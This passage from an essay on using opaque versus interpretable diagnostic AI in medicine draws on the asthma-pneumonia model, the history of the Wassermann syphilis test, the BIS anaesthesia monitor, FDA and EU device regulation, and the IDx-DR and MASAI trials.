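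This supports Hatherley and his co-authors' claim that a more accurate model need not lead to better decisions, but gives less support to their preference for interpretable models. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected that physicians might reason better with less prescriptive advice, but a single recommendation worked better than a list of treatments to avoid, which led physicians to choose one of the best treatments only 43% of the time.

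None of these experiments compared a less accurate interpretable model with a more accurate opaque one, and none measured outcomes for real patients. Most tested explanations or sources added to a model's output. Hatherley and colleagues consider such additions inadequate, because an account of what influenced an output may give the doctor no good reason to believe it. Their claim that the less accurate model could produce better outcomes is therefore plausible but untested. London's claim that patients are worse off when doctors choose the less accurate model is also untested where doctors make the final decision.

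### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

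The team was also testing a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Because asthma is regarded as a serious danger in pneumonia, the researchers asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, get to hospital sooner, and often go straight to intensive care.

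Nobody saw the rule in the neural network, though people usually tell this as a story about what the network learned. The researchers inferred that it must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they abandoned it because they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt care, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

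Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of interpretable model. It calculates a separate risk score for each factor and adds them up, along with scores for a few pairs of factors:

total score = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + ...

The total is the logarithm of the odds of death. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. If the other scores are zero, being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 14%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which lowers it to 8%. Doctors can look at a graph of each score and remove or redraw any that would be dangerous to use.

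The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less interpretable method. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks on these data. If so, a hospital would lose no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model, and London's charge of "lethal prejudice" wouldn't apply.

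The new model had learned that asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease all lowered the risk, probably for similar reasons. The rule-learning program had missed the pattern for chest pain. So an interpretable model can expose misleading patterns in the data, but the data may still contain others that it misses.

London, by contrast, thinks the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who would be safe without that care. He adds that a hospital could use such predictions to find patients who need more than normal care. Caruana largely agrees that the prediction isn't wrong in itself, and points out that an insurance company estimating its costs would want a model that counted asthma as lowering the risk of death.

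They disagree about how to prevent the misuse. London recommends testing a model on the exact decision it will support. Old records couldn't provide that test because they didn't show what would have happened to the asthmatic patients if they had been sent home. The researchers had planned a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it. A trial might have exposed the error, but only after doctors had sent home some patients who had both asthma and pneumonia.

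London has a good reply to this. Nobody needed to look inside the network to know that all the patients in the data had received treatment, so their records couldn't show who would be safe without treatment. Someone who took this seriously would have stopped the project before any trial. But the same reasoning counts against the interpretable model, even after doctors have corrected it for asthma. They can correct only the patterns that strike them as odd, and treatment may have distorted others that look reasonable.

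Theunissen and Browning doubt that an explanation would have helped, because it would only have listed asthma as an important factor, and no single entry in the data represented intensive care. They would instead tell doctors that each prediction is based on the patient receiving the usual care. That warning would be useful, but in Caruana's account, a readable rule about asthma led the doctors to think about the care these patients received.

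The doctors only needed to see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They could have learned this from the neural network too, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the results. The data set that Caruana's team reused recorded only 46 facts about each patient, so researchers could have checked each one this way, though not every combination. An X-ray model has no such list of named facts to check. DeGrave and his colleagues knew to swap the letters on their COVID-19 X-rays only because heat maps had first led them to suspect the letters.

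## Diagnostic tests used before they were understood

Drugs are an imperfect precedent for diagnostic models, because a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. A closer precedent is a test that doctors relied on before anyone knew why it worked, such as the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis that August von Wassermann, Albert Neisser and Carl Bruck published in 1906. Its inventors were wrong about what it detected. Doctors used it and its close relatives for more than forty years before a different test showed how many positive results were false.

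### How the Wassermann reaction worked

Syphilis is a sexually transmitted infection caused by the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. After an early sore and rash, it can become latent, causing no symptoms for years, and can later damage the heart or brain. A blood test could therefore find infected people who seemed healthy when a doctor examined them.

The test relied on complement, a group of proteins in fresh blood that help antibodies destroy foreign cells. It had four steps:

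1. Heat the patient's serum, the fluid left after blood clots, to destroy its complement but not its antibodies.
2. Add a measured amount of complement from a guinea pig, and an extract of liver from a baby who had died of syphilis.
3. Wait. If antibodies in the serum bind to something in the extract, they use up the complement.
4. Add red blood cells coated with antibodies. Any remaining complement bursts them.

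The result was negative if the cells burst and positive if they stayed whole, which meant that something had used up the complement. The inventors thought the liver supplied the bacterium and the patient supplied antibodies to it.

*Notes on Clinical Methods* (1908) describes Fleischmann's early check of a syphilis test, in which none of 38 patients without the disease tested positive. It concludes that a positive result could be regarded as diagnostic if others confirmed this finding. But 38 patients are too few to support that conclusion, because a test that wrongly flagged 1% of people without syphilis would still give no false positives among 38 such patients about two times in three.

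### Extracts of healthy tissue

Evidence against the theory soon emerged. *The Wassermann Reaction* (1909) records that serum from people with syphilis also reacted with extracts of normal organs and with lecithin, an ordinary fatty substance. Healthy organs do not contain the bacterium, so antibodies to it could not explain these reactions. *The Use of "Antigens" in Diagnosis by the Wassermann Reaction* (1919) describes laboratories that routinely used human heart for the test.

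Williamson (1913), in *Pathology*, reported that an extract of what researchers believed to be the syphilis bacterium, grown in a test tube, was worse at diagnosing syphilis than the original tissue extract. *Long-Term In Vitro Culture of the Syphilis Spirochete Treponema pallidum subsp. pallidum* reports that early claims to have grown the bacterium could not be reproduced or came from contaminated cultures, so Williamson's result is weak evidence against the theory.

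The French dermatologist Georges Thibierge complained that the Wassermann test measured "substances of unknown composition" using other unknown substances (*Apparent Deviations of the Wassermann Reaction*, 1919). He still thought doctors should use it, with caution.

The Polish physician and bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck used the Wassermann test for syphilis as the main case in his book *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). He argued that this valuable test came from false assumptions and first experiments that nobody could reproduce. In his account, early versions detected only 15–20% of cases, and laboratories raised this to 70–90% by adjusting the extracts, the quantities and the point at which they called a result positive. They persisted partly because people had believed for centuries that syphilis corrupted the blood. Fleck concluded that a scientific fact is the work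 of a "thought collective", a community with shared assumptions and skills, and that no single discoverer deserves the credit.

Fleck's history helps defenders of opaque models, because it shows that people can greatly improve a test without a correct theory of it. Developers do something similar when they train a network. But the laboratories adjusted the Wassermann reaction on patients whose doctors thought they already knew the diagnosis. Those results could not show how the test would perform in people with no other sign of syphilis.

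In 1941 the American biochemist Mary Pangborn isolated the active substance from beef heart and proposed the name cardiolipin, or "heart lipid" (Cyberlipid). Cardiolipin is a fatty molecule in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Healthy tissue had worked in the test because it also contains cardiolipin. Laboratories could now make the test from purified ingredients, but researchers still did not know why people with syphilis produce antibodies to cardiolipin. *Acquired syphilis*, a 2025 review, attributes the antibodies to cardiolipin that the bacteria release as they break down, while other researchers think much of the cardiolipin comes from damaged human cells.

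### A test that used the bacterium itself

Robert Nelson and Manfred Mayer of Johns Hopkins University introduced a more specific test for syphilis in *Immobilization of Treponema Pallidum in Vitro by Antibody Produced in Syphilitic Infection* (1949). They put live bacteria from infected rabbits in a fluid that kept them moving, then added a patient's serum and guinea-pig complement. Antibodies to the bacterium would stop the movement, so after 16 hours they counted how many of 50 bacteria were still moving.

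The test was negative in all 20 healthy people and positive in all 20 patients with secondary syphilis, the stage that usually brings a rash. It detected the first stage less reliably, with clear positives in only 10 of 20 patients.

Nelson and Mayer also showed that the two tests detected different antibodies. They mixed serum from infected rabbits with the fatty extract used in the older test and removed the clumps that formed. After two rounds, the serum no longer reacted in the older test, but it still stopped the bacteria as well as before. A person could therefore have the antibodies that the older test detected without having antibodies to the bacterium.

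Doctors had known since about 1910 that syphilis tests could give false positives, but they had not known how common these were. *Serological Tests for Syphilis* (Cayton, 1966) explains that they had at first tested mainly people who were likely to have the disease. When they began testing pregnant women and blood donors, few of whom had syphilis, the same error rate made a much larger share of the positive results false. In Cayton's example, 3 of 1,003 people have syphilis and the test wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so 10 of the 13 positive results are false.

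The other reason was that doctors often had nothing to check the test against. They diagnosed latent syphilis largely from the blood test itself, so a healthy person with a false positive looked exactly like a patient with latent disease, and more records of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

### Who received false positives

Carpenter, Boak and Miller (1956), in *Serologic Diagnosis of Syphilis*, used the new test on 3,934 patients who had a positive result on a standard test but no history of the disease. The new test was negative in 2,148 of them (55%). Among 400 pregnant women with the same result and no history of the disease, it was negative in 292 (73%).

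These shares do not apply to every positive result, because doctors mostly sent puzzling cases for the new test. *Treponemal Tests in Diagnosis of Syphilis and Biologic False Positive Reactors* (Fiumara, 1960) studied 703 people in Massachusetts who kept testing positive without other evidence of syphilis, and classed 22% as false positives. The share was 37% among private patients and 18% among clinic patients, probably because syphilis was rarer among private patients.

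The law required many healthy people to take the older tests. By the late 1930s, 26 American states had laws meant to stop infected people from marrying. *Time* reported that 358 of 26,646 premarital tests in New York City were positive. According to the CDC (2024), the US public health agency, false positives occur in about 0.2–0.8% of the population. At those rates, between 53 and 213 of the 358 New Yorkers did not have syphilis. The true number could have been higher, since laboratories then used cruder extracts.

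A false positive for syphilis could delay or end an engagement, or lead a spouse to suspect an affair. Before penicillin became available in the 1940s, it could also lead to a year or more of injections of arsenic compounds, which sometimes damaged the liver and occasionally killed. Nobody knows how many people without syphilis went through this. False negatives did harm too. Thibierge warned that when doctors dismissed early sores after a negative test, the patients went on to infect others.

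Once doctors could recognise false positives, they found that many people whose false positives persisted developed lupus, an autoimmune disease, years later. In the 1980s, doctors in London measured antibodies to cardiolipin directly and linked them to blood clots and repeated miscarriage, a condition now called antiphospholipid syndrome. Some of the pregnant women with false positives may therefore have had a real illness that doctors mistook for syphilis. Many cases are still unexplained. *In-depth evaluation of false-positive biological reactions in the syphilis serological diagnosis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no known cause in 34.5% of 87 patients.

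### A single number for depth of anaesthesia

Anaesthetists use a modern test that is partly unexplained, the bispectral index (BIS) monitor, which the FDA cleared in 1996. The monitor records the brain's electrical activity, or electroencephalogram (EEG), through sensors on the patient's forehead and converts it into a number from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). The manufacturer recommends keeping the number between 40 and 60 during surgery.

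The monitor combines several features of the EEG signal, such as the balance of fast and slow waves and the length of any near-silent stretches. Its developers chose the features and their weights by fitting them to recordings from people under anaesthesia. They published an outline but kept the full formula secret. An anaesthetist interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) said of such monitors, "We just get a number," and added that someone skilled can judge from the raw EEG whether the number is far off.

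In 2022 the anaesthetist Christopher Connor published a reconstruction of the formula, based on the software in an old monitor. His reconstruction made the calculation less secret but could not explain why those features change when a patient loses consciousness.

The main trials tested whether the monitor prevents awareness, in which a patient wakes during surgery and remembers it. In the B-Aware trial (2004), Paul Myles and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,463 high-risk patients to BIS monitoring or routine care. Two patients in the BIS group had awareness, compared with 11 in the routine care group.

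Michael Avidan and his colleagues then compared BIS with a simpler method, an alarm that sounds if the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath leaves a set range. B-Unaware (2008), a trial of about 2,000 high-risk patients, found two definite cases in each group. The larger BAG-RECALL trial (2011) found 7 cases among 2,861 patients in the BIS group and 2 among 2,852 in the gas group. That difference could have been due to chance, but it did not favour BIS.

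George Mashour and his colleagues compared BIS alerts with gas alerts in a trial of 21,601 patients who were not selected for high risk. They stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a difference. Definite awareness occurred in 0.08% of patients with BIS alerts and 0.12% of those with gas alerts.

The gas method does not work for patients who receive only injected anaesthetics. In a Chinese trial of 5,228 such patients, published in 2011, awareness occurred in 0.14% of patients with BIS and 0.65% without it. Together, the trials suggest BIS is useful when the alternative is an anaesthetist's judgement alone, and adds little when staff can measure the gas and set an alarm. For the same reason, hospitals should compare an opaque diagnostic model with the best simple method available.

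The BIS monitor can also wrongly indicate that a paralysed person is unconscious, an error that these trials were not designed to find. In 2015 Peter Schuller and his colleagues tested the monitor on ten volunteers who had been given muscle relaxants but no anaesthetic. The volunteers were awake but could not move, and the BIS value fell as low as 44, within the range recommended for surgery. A study of three volunteers had found a similar fall in 2003. The monitor seems to rely partly on electrical activity from the forehead muscles, which muscle relaxants suppress. This is a serious weakness, because patients who have had these drugs cannot move to show that they are awake.

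### Scanners and laboratory tests

Durán and Jongsma compare opaque models with MRI scanners, a version of the common argument that doctors already rely on equipment they cannot explain. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give laboratory tests as another example. Several intensive-care staff whom McLennan and colleagues interviewed made the same point about their own equipment. One said they did not really understand how a dialysis machine does "almost anything that it does", but trusted its safety record and continuous monitoring.

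These examples show that a doctor need not understand every tool personally, but not that a tool is safe when nobody understands it. Engineers understand MRI scanners, so they can scan an object with known contents, compare the image with the object and trace any fault. They can also warn doctors that a metal implant will distort the picture.

Manufacturers' understanding of laboratory tests can protect patients in the same way. In 2017 the FDA warned that high doses of biotin, a vitamin sold for hair and nails, could interfere with many blood tests. One patient had died after a test for heart damage gave a falsely low result. Most doctors did not know that these tests use biotin to hold the molecules being measured in place. The manufacturers did, so they could identify which tests were at risk, including those that had not yet harmed anyone.

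Engineers can still miss errors in a device they understand. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and his colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. When the oximeter showed a safe-looking 92–96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients, probably because skin pigment absorbs some of the light the device shines through the finger. Engineers knew enough to explain this, and smaller studies had pointed to the problem decades earlier, but hospitals kept using the devices without correcting for it.

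### Confirming an unexplained result

Laboratories still use tests descended from the Wassermann reaction, partly because they help show whether treatment is working. The CDC describes following a positive result with a test for antibodies to the syphilis bacterium. This second test is better understood but can give false positives. *Factors associated with false positive results in serological testing for syphilis* cites a Brazilian study in which 18% of blood donors who screened positive on one such test did not have syphilis.

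A hospital could use an opaque diagnostic model in the same way, as a first test that leads to a better one. This can be worthwhile. Even among Fiumara's puzzling cases, 78% of the people with positive results had evidence of infection, so doctors who ignored those results would have missed many infections.

The Wassermann reaction is a precedent for using an unexplained test, but a poor one for treating its result as final. Because the test was accurate in known cases, doctors overestimated its accuracy in healthy people, and they could not measure the difference until they had a test that worked in another way. If a model is said to detect a disease before any other test can, researchers may have to spend years following both the people it flags and those it clears to find out how often it is wrong.

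## What drug regulation asks in place of a mechanism, and what diagnostic AI is asked

A company can sell a drug in the United States without knowing how it works. It must show in controlled studies that the drug works, specify the patients and doses it is for, tell doctors if the mechanism is unknown, and report harm once the drug is on sale. Diagnostic software must meet looser versions of some of these conditions, and one US rule exempts certain software from review if doctors can check the basis of its advice for themselves.

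According to Premise 3, opaque models can have evidence as good as the evidence for unexplained drugs. Whether they do depends partly on the law, because good evidence is expensive and companies rarely collect more than regulators require.

### Controlled evidence before sale

From 1938 a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The requirement doesn't mention mechanisms. The FDA has usually wanted two such studies, though since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one study with supporting evidence.

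FDA regulations don't require a controlled study to include a placebo group. They allow comparison with past patients in special circumstances, such as when a drug's effect is self-evident, and give general anaesthetics as an example. Ether would need the same exception under the narrower version of premise 2.

The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, with help from expert panels. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. "Ineffective" meant that the company lacked good evidence, so some of these drugs may have worked. But the review covered drugs that doctors trusted as well as those they doubted, so it is a fairer sample than Prasad's count of overturned practices. Almost a third of the products had passed the earlier safety review and gone on sale without sound evidence that they worked.

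Today's standard is less strict than it sounds. Nicholas Downing and his colleagues studied the drugs the FDA first approved between 2005 and 2012. For about 45% of the approved uses, all the main trials measured a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test result, which researchers expect to be linked to better health. Suppressing extra heartbeats was also a surrogate outcome. Still, nearly nine in ten of all the main trials were randomised.

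### Clearance by similarity

Most AI models reach the American market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law on medical devices. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, meaning that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't make the new one less safe or effective. The FDA may ask for performance tests, but usually not for a trial in patients. The requirements are stricter for De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and for premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and is the closest to a drug approval.

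*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. Of these, 877 (97%) came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo review and two through premarket approval.

Clearance by similarity resembles the approval of a generic drug, whose maker doesn't have to repeat the original trials. But a generic contains the same molecule as a drug that passed those trials, whereas a new diagnostic model is different software from the device it resembles, and that older device may never have had a trial. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices without AI. Windecker and colleagues add that a company may base its application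 on a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose the first device of its kind has a sensitivity of 90%, and the FDA accepts a drop of two percentage points. If each new device is compared only with the previous one, the sixth could have a sensitivity of 80% with every manufacturer following the rule.

### How many models have been tested in trials

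In the latest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found them for only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%). They classed 30 of these trials as prospective, meaning that investigators collected the data during the trial, and four as retrospective. Most measured accuracy or another surrogate, and only three had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as death or serious illness. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of those had a registered trial.

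Windecker and colleagues got a more generous count from what manufacturers had told the FDA. Of the 903 devices, 505 had a clinical study, but the public documents didn't give the study design for 259 of them. Forty-one devices had a prospective study without randomisation and 12 had a randomised one. Together these are 6% of all the devices, although the true share could be higher.

These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through the FDA's summaries, so they would tend to miss trials that independent researchers ran after a device went on sale. The FDA's list also includes products that don't diagnose anything. One entry in Lin and colleagues' data is a family of PET/CT scanners with AI features. Few people would expect a trial to measure whether software that sharpens an image reduces deaths. Old records can also be good evidence of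 accuracy if they come from enough hospitals.

The shortage of trials may not be specific to AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with ordinary devices, most of which also reach the market by showing similarity to existing ones. But the precedent argument compares models with drugs, and the gap in trial evidence between those two is very large. Opaque models can have the kind of evidence drugs have, as premise 3 says, but very few do.

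### Indications, doses and labels

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label along with the dose. Lithium's US label covers manic and mixed episodes of bipolar disorder and the prevention of further episodes, in patients aged seven and over. For an acute episode it gives a target blood level of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre. At the top is a boxed warning that poisoning can occur close to this range, and that doctors should make sure prompt blood tests are available before starting treatment.

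US regulations also require the label to summarise what is known about the drug's mechanism in humans, or to state that it isn't known. A lithium label reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral includes the sentence "The mechanism of action of lithium as mood stabilizing agent is unknown." The sentence takes up one line in a long document about whom to treat, how much to give and what to watch for.

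Doctors may still prescribe a drug for a use that isn't on the label. David Radley and his colleagues estimated that 21% of American office prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were for such uses, and that about three-quarters of those uses had little or no scientific support. Prescribing in practice is therefore a weaker precedent for opaque diagnostic AI than the approval rules suggest.

An AI device also has an authorised use, such as detecting retinopathy in adults with diabetes. Its closest equivalent to a dose is the threshold at which the model flags a patient, and a doctor needs to know the error rates at that threshold. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Only 166 summaries (24%) included a sensitivity, and 31 (4.5%) included the study participants' demographics. Manufacturers may tell their customers more, but outsiders can't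 check those claims against a public record.

The median study size was 300 people among the summaries that reported one. If a fifth of those people had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% could be wrong by nearly eight percentage points in either direction.

No US rule requires a device's label to state that nobody can explain its outputs. Such a statement would be easy to add. Lithium's label has a similar one, but the label is useful mainly because of the other information on it.

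### Reporting harm after sale

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect as many as one in 1,000 people who take the drug. Drug companies therefore have to keep reporting harms after a drug goes on sale, and must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about a reaction that is serious and unexpected. The FDA can also order further studies.

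Reports from doctors are best at revealing unusual harms, like the limb defects that thalidomide caused, and bad at revealing that a drug makes a common illness more common. In 2004 Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a painkiller designed to block only COX-2, after a trial in people with a history of bowel polyps. Those taking the drug had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.8 on placebo. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack on rofecoxib had no way to tell whether the drug had caused it.

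Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. But a diagnostic model's typical failure is even harder to recognise than rofecoxib's, because a cancer the model missed looks like any other cancer that doctors found late. The model's error may go unnoticed, especially if a radiologist also read the scan as normal.

The reports that reach the FDA fit this pattern. Lin and colleagues found 489 of them, for only 36 of the 691 devices. They covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, for reasons that included low batteries, flipped images, wrong doses and scans that went to more than one patient. Only one entry in the list of recalled devices gives low sensitivity of the software as the reason, but this doesn't show that the other models rarely missed disease.

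*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of device reports for 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. The reports also lacked information on whether the data used to train and test a model represented the patients it would serve, although this is one of the main sources of risk. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

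Estimates of the share of AI devices that manufacturers have recalled are fairly consistent, at about 5 or 6%. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues) analyzed 950 devices and found that nearly half the recalls came within a year of clearance. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information about clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a recall.

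Windecker and colleagues' figures show the same association. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a reported clinical study and 7.5% of the others. Hardware could explain much of this difference, so the figures don't show that studies prevent recalls. Companies recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only products, and hardware faults such as a bad battery are unrelated to how well anyone tested the model.

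### Software that doctors can check for themselves

Drug law doesn't require an explanation, but US law on decision-support software gives some weight to one. In 2016 Congress removed certain programs from the legal definition of a medical device, so that their makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell them. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that law. A program is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

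1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

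The first criterion excludes the models that philosophers discuss most from the exemption. Software that reads X-rays, mammograms or retinal photographs is a device no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings could be exempt, but not if it also examined the image.

In the version of 29 January 2026, the FDA still thinks that a program fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction instead of a list of options. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack within the next 24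 hours.

Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry has little time to review a program's suggestion. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of its earlier wording on urgent decisions from the third criterion but still considers urgency under the fourth. A program that warns of sepsis would therefore probably not qualify. The FDA also notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, gets worse when people have to act quickly.

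The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion are more permissive than the criterion itself, which seems to rule out opaque models. The developer should describe in plain language the program's purpose, its inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The program should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from understanding how the program applied its logic to the patient. But it lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and it doesn't require a faithful account of how each output arose. An opaque model with good documentation might therefore qualify, although the guidance isn't binding and doesn't settle the question.

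For drugs, good evidence can make up for a missing explanation. The exemption does almost the opposite, letting a program go on sale without the FDA checking its accuracy if it gives doctors enough information to judge its advice. This is reasonable for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, since a doctor can read the guideline, but riskier when the advice is based on a statistical model. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who thought a source supported a language model's wrong answer usually abandoned their own right one. Doctors may therefore miss an error even when they can review the basis of a recommendation.

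### European duties

In the European Union, the law on medical devices already requires most diagnostic software to have a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. The AI Act of 2024 classes this software as high-risk and adds duties. Manufacturers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and achieve appropriate accuracy. They must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee it.

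The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to disregard or override the output, and must know about automation bias. These requirements don't ban opaque models or demand randomised trials. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, but this right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that triage emergency patients but not medical devices in general.

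Medical devices were due to come under these duties on 2 August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028, and moved the date for the separately listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply to them directly. Until the new dates, European patients depend mainly on the older device law, which requires clinical evidence but not necessarily a trial.

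### A retinal screening system that works alone

Some developers have done more than the law demanded of most devices. In 2018 Michael Abràmoff and his colleagues published a trial of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer a patient with diabetes to an eye specialist. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography learned it in four hours. The developers locked the system before the trial began, and an independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from photographs that showed more of the retina and a second type of scan.

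Like a good drug trial, this one had preset targets, which were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. In the 819 people with complete results, the system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The uncertainty range for sensitivity was about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target. The FDA authorised the system through De Novo review in April 2018.

The trial measured accuracy in the kind of clinic where doctors would use the system, which addresses much of Grote's worry about new hospitals. But every participant had the same tests, so it couldn't show whether screening this way saves anyone's sight. A later randomised trial by Risa Wolf and her colleagues tested whether AI screening gets more people examined, with 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes. Only 22% of those told to see an eye specialist did so within six months, whereas everyone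 assigned to an AI examination completed it, which was almost guaranteed because it took place during a clinic visit. The more informative result is that 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result (64%) went on to see a specialist. Neither trial measured participants' sight years later.

### The MASAI trial

The largest trial of diagnostic AI run like a drug trial was MASAI, in Swedish breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

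In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other, an AI system first rated each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the system marked suspicious areas. An interim analysis had found that the AI-supported method reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate doesn't directly measure deaths, but it is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening because finding more harmless tumours can't improve it.

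ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on material from *The Lancet*, gives the counts. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 screened without it (1.76 per 1,000). It presents the difference as a 12% reduction due to AI, but the trial doesn't establish that. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI really does reduce the rate by 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

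The investigators had set out to show only that AI was not much worse. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the trial met that standard because the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. It gives good evidence that hospitals can save much of radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but either difference could be due to chance.

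Radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may help. Others may have been harmless, like most of the extra thyroid tumours in South Korea. If so, they raised the measured sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The next rounds of screening should help show how many there were of each kind.

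MASAI was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the investigators didn't record race or ethnicity. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial didn't assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

The trial tested the software and radiologists together, so its result doesn't depend on anyone explaining the model. When the system marked an area, a radiologist could look at it and judge for herself. But when the system rated a mammogram as low risk, only one radiologist read it instead of two, and nobody could explain the low score. The overall result is good evidence for accepting the risk of relying on these scores, just as a drug trial is evidence for accepting a treatment that will fail some patients.

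### Trials of language models

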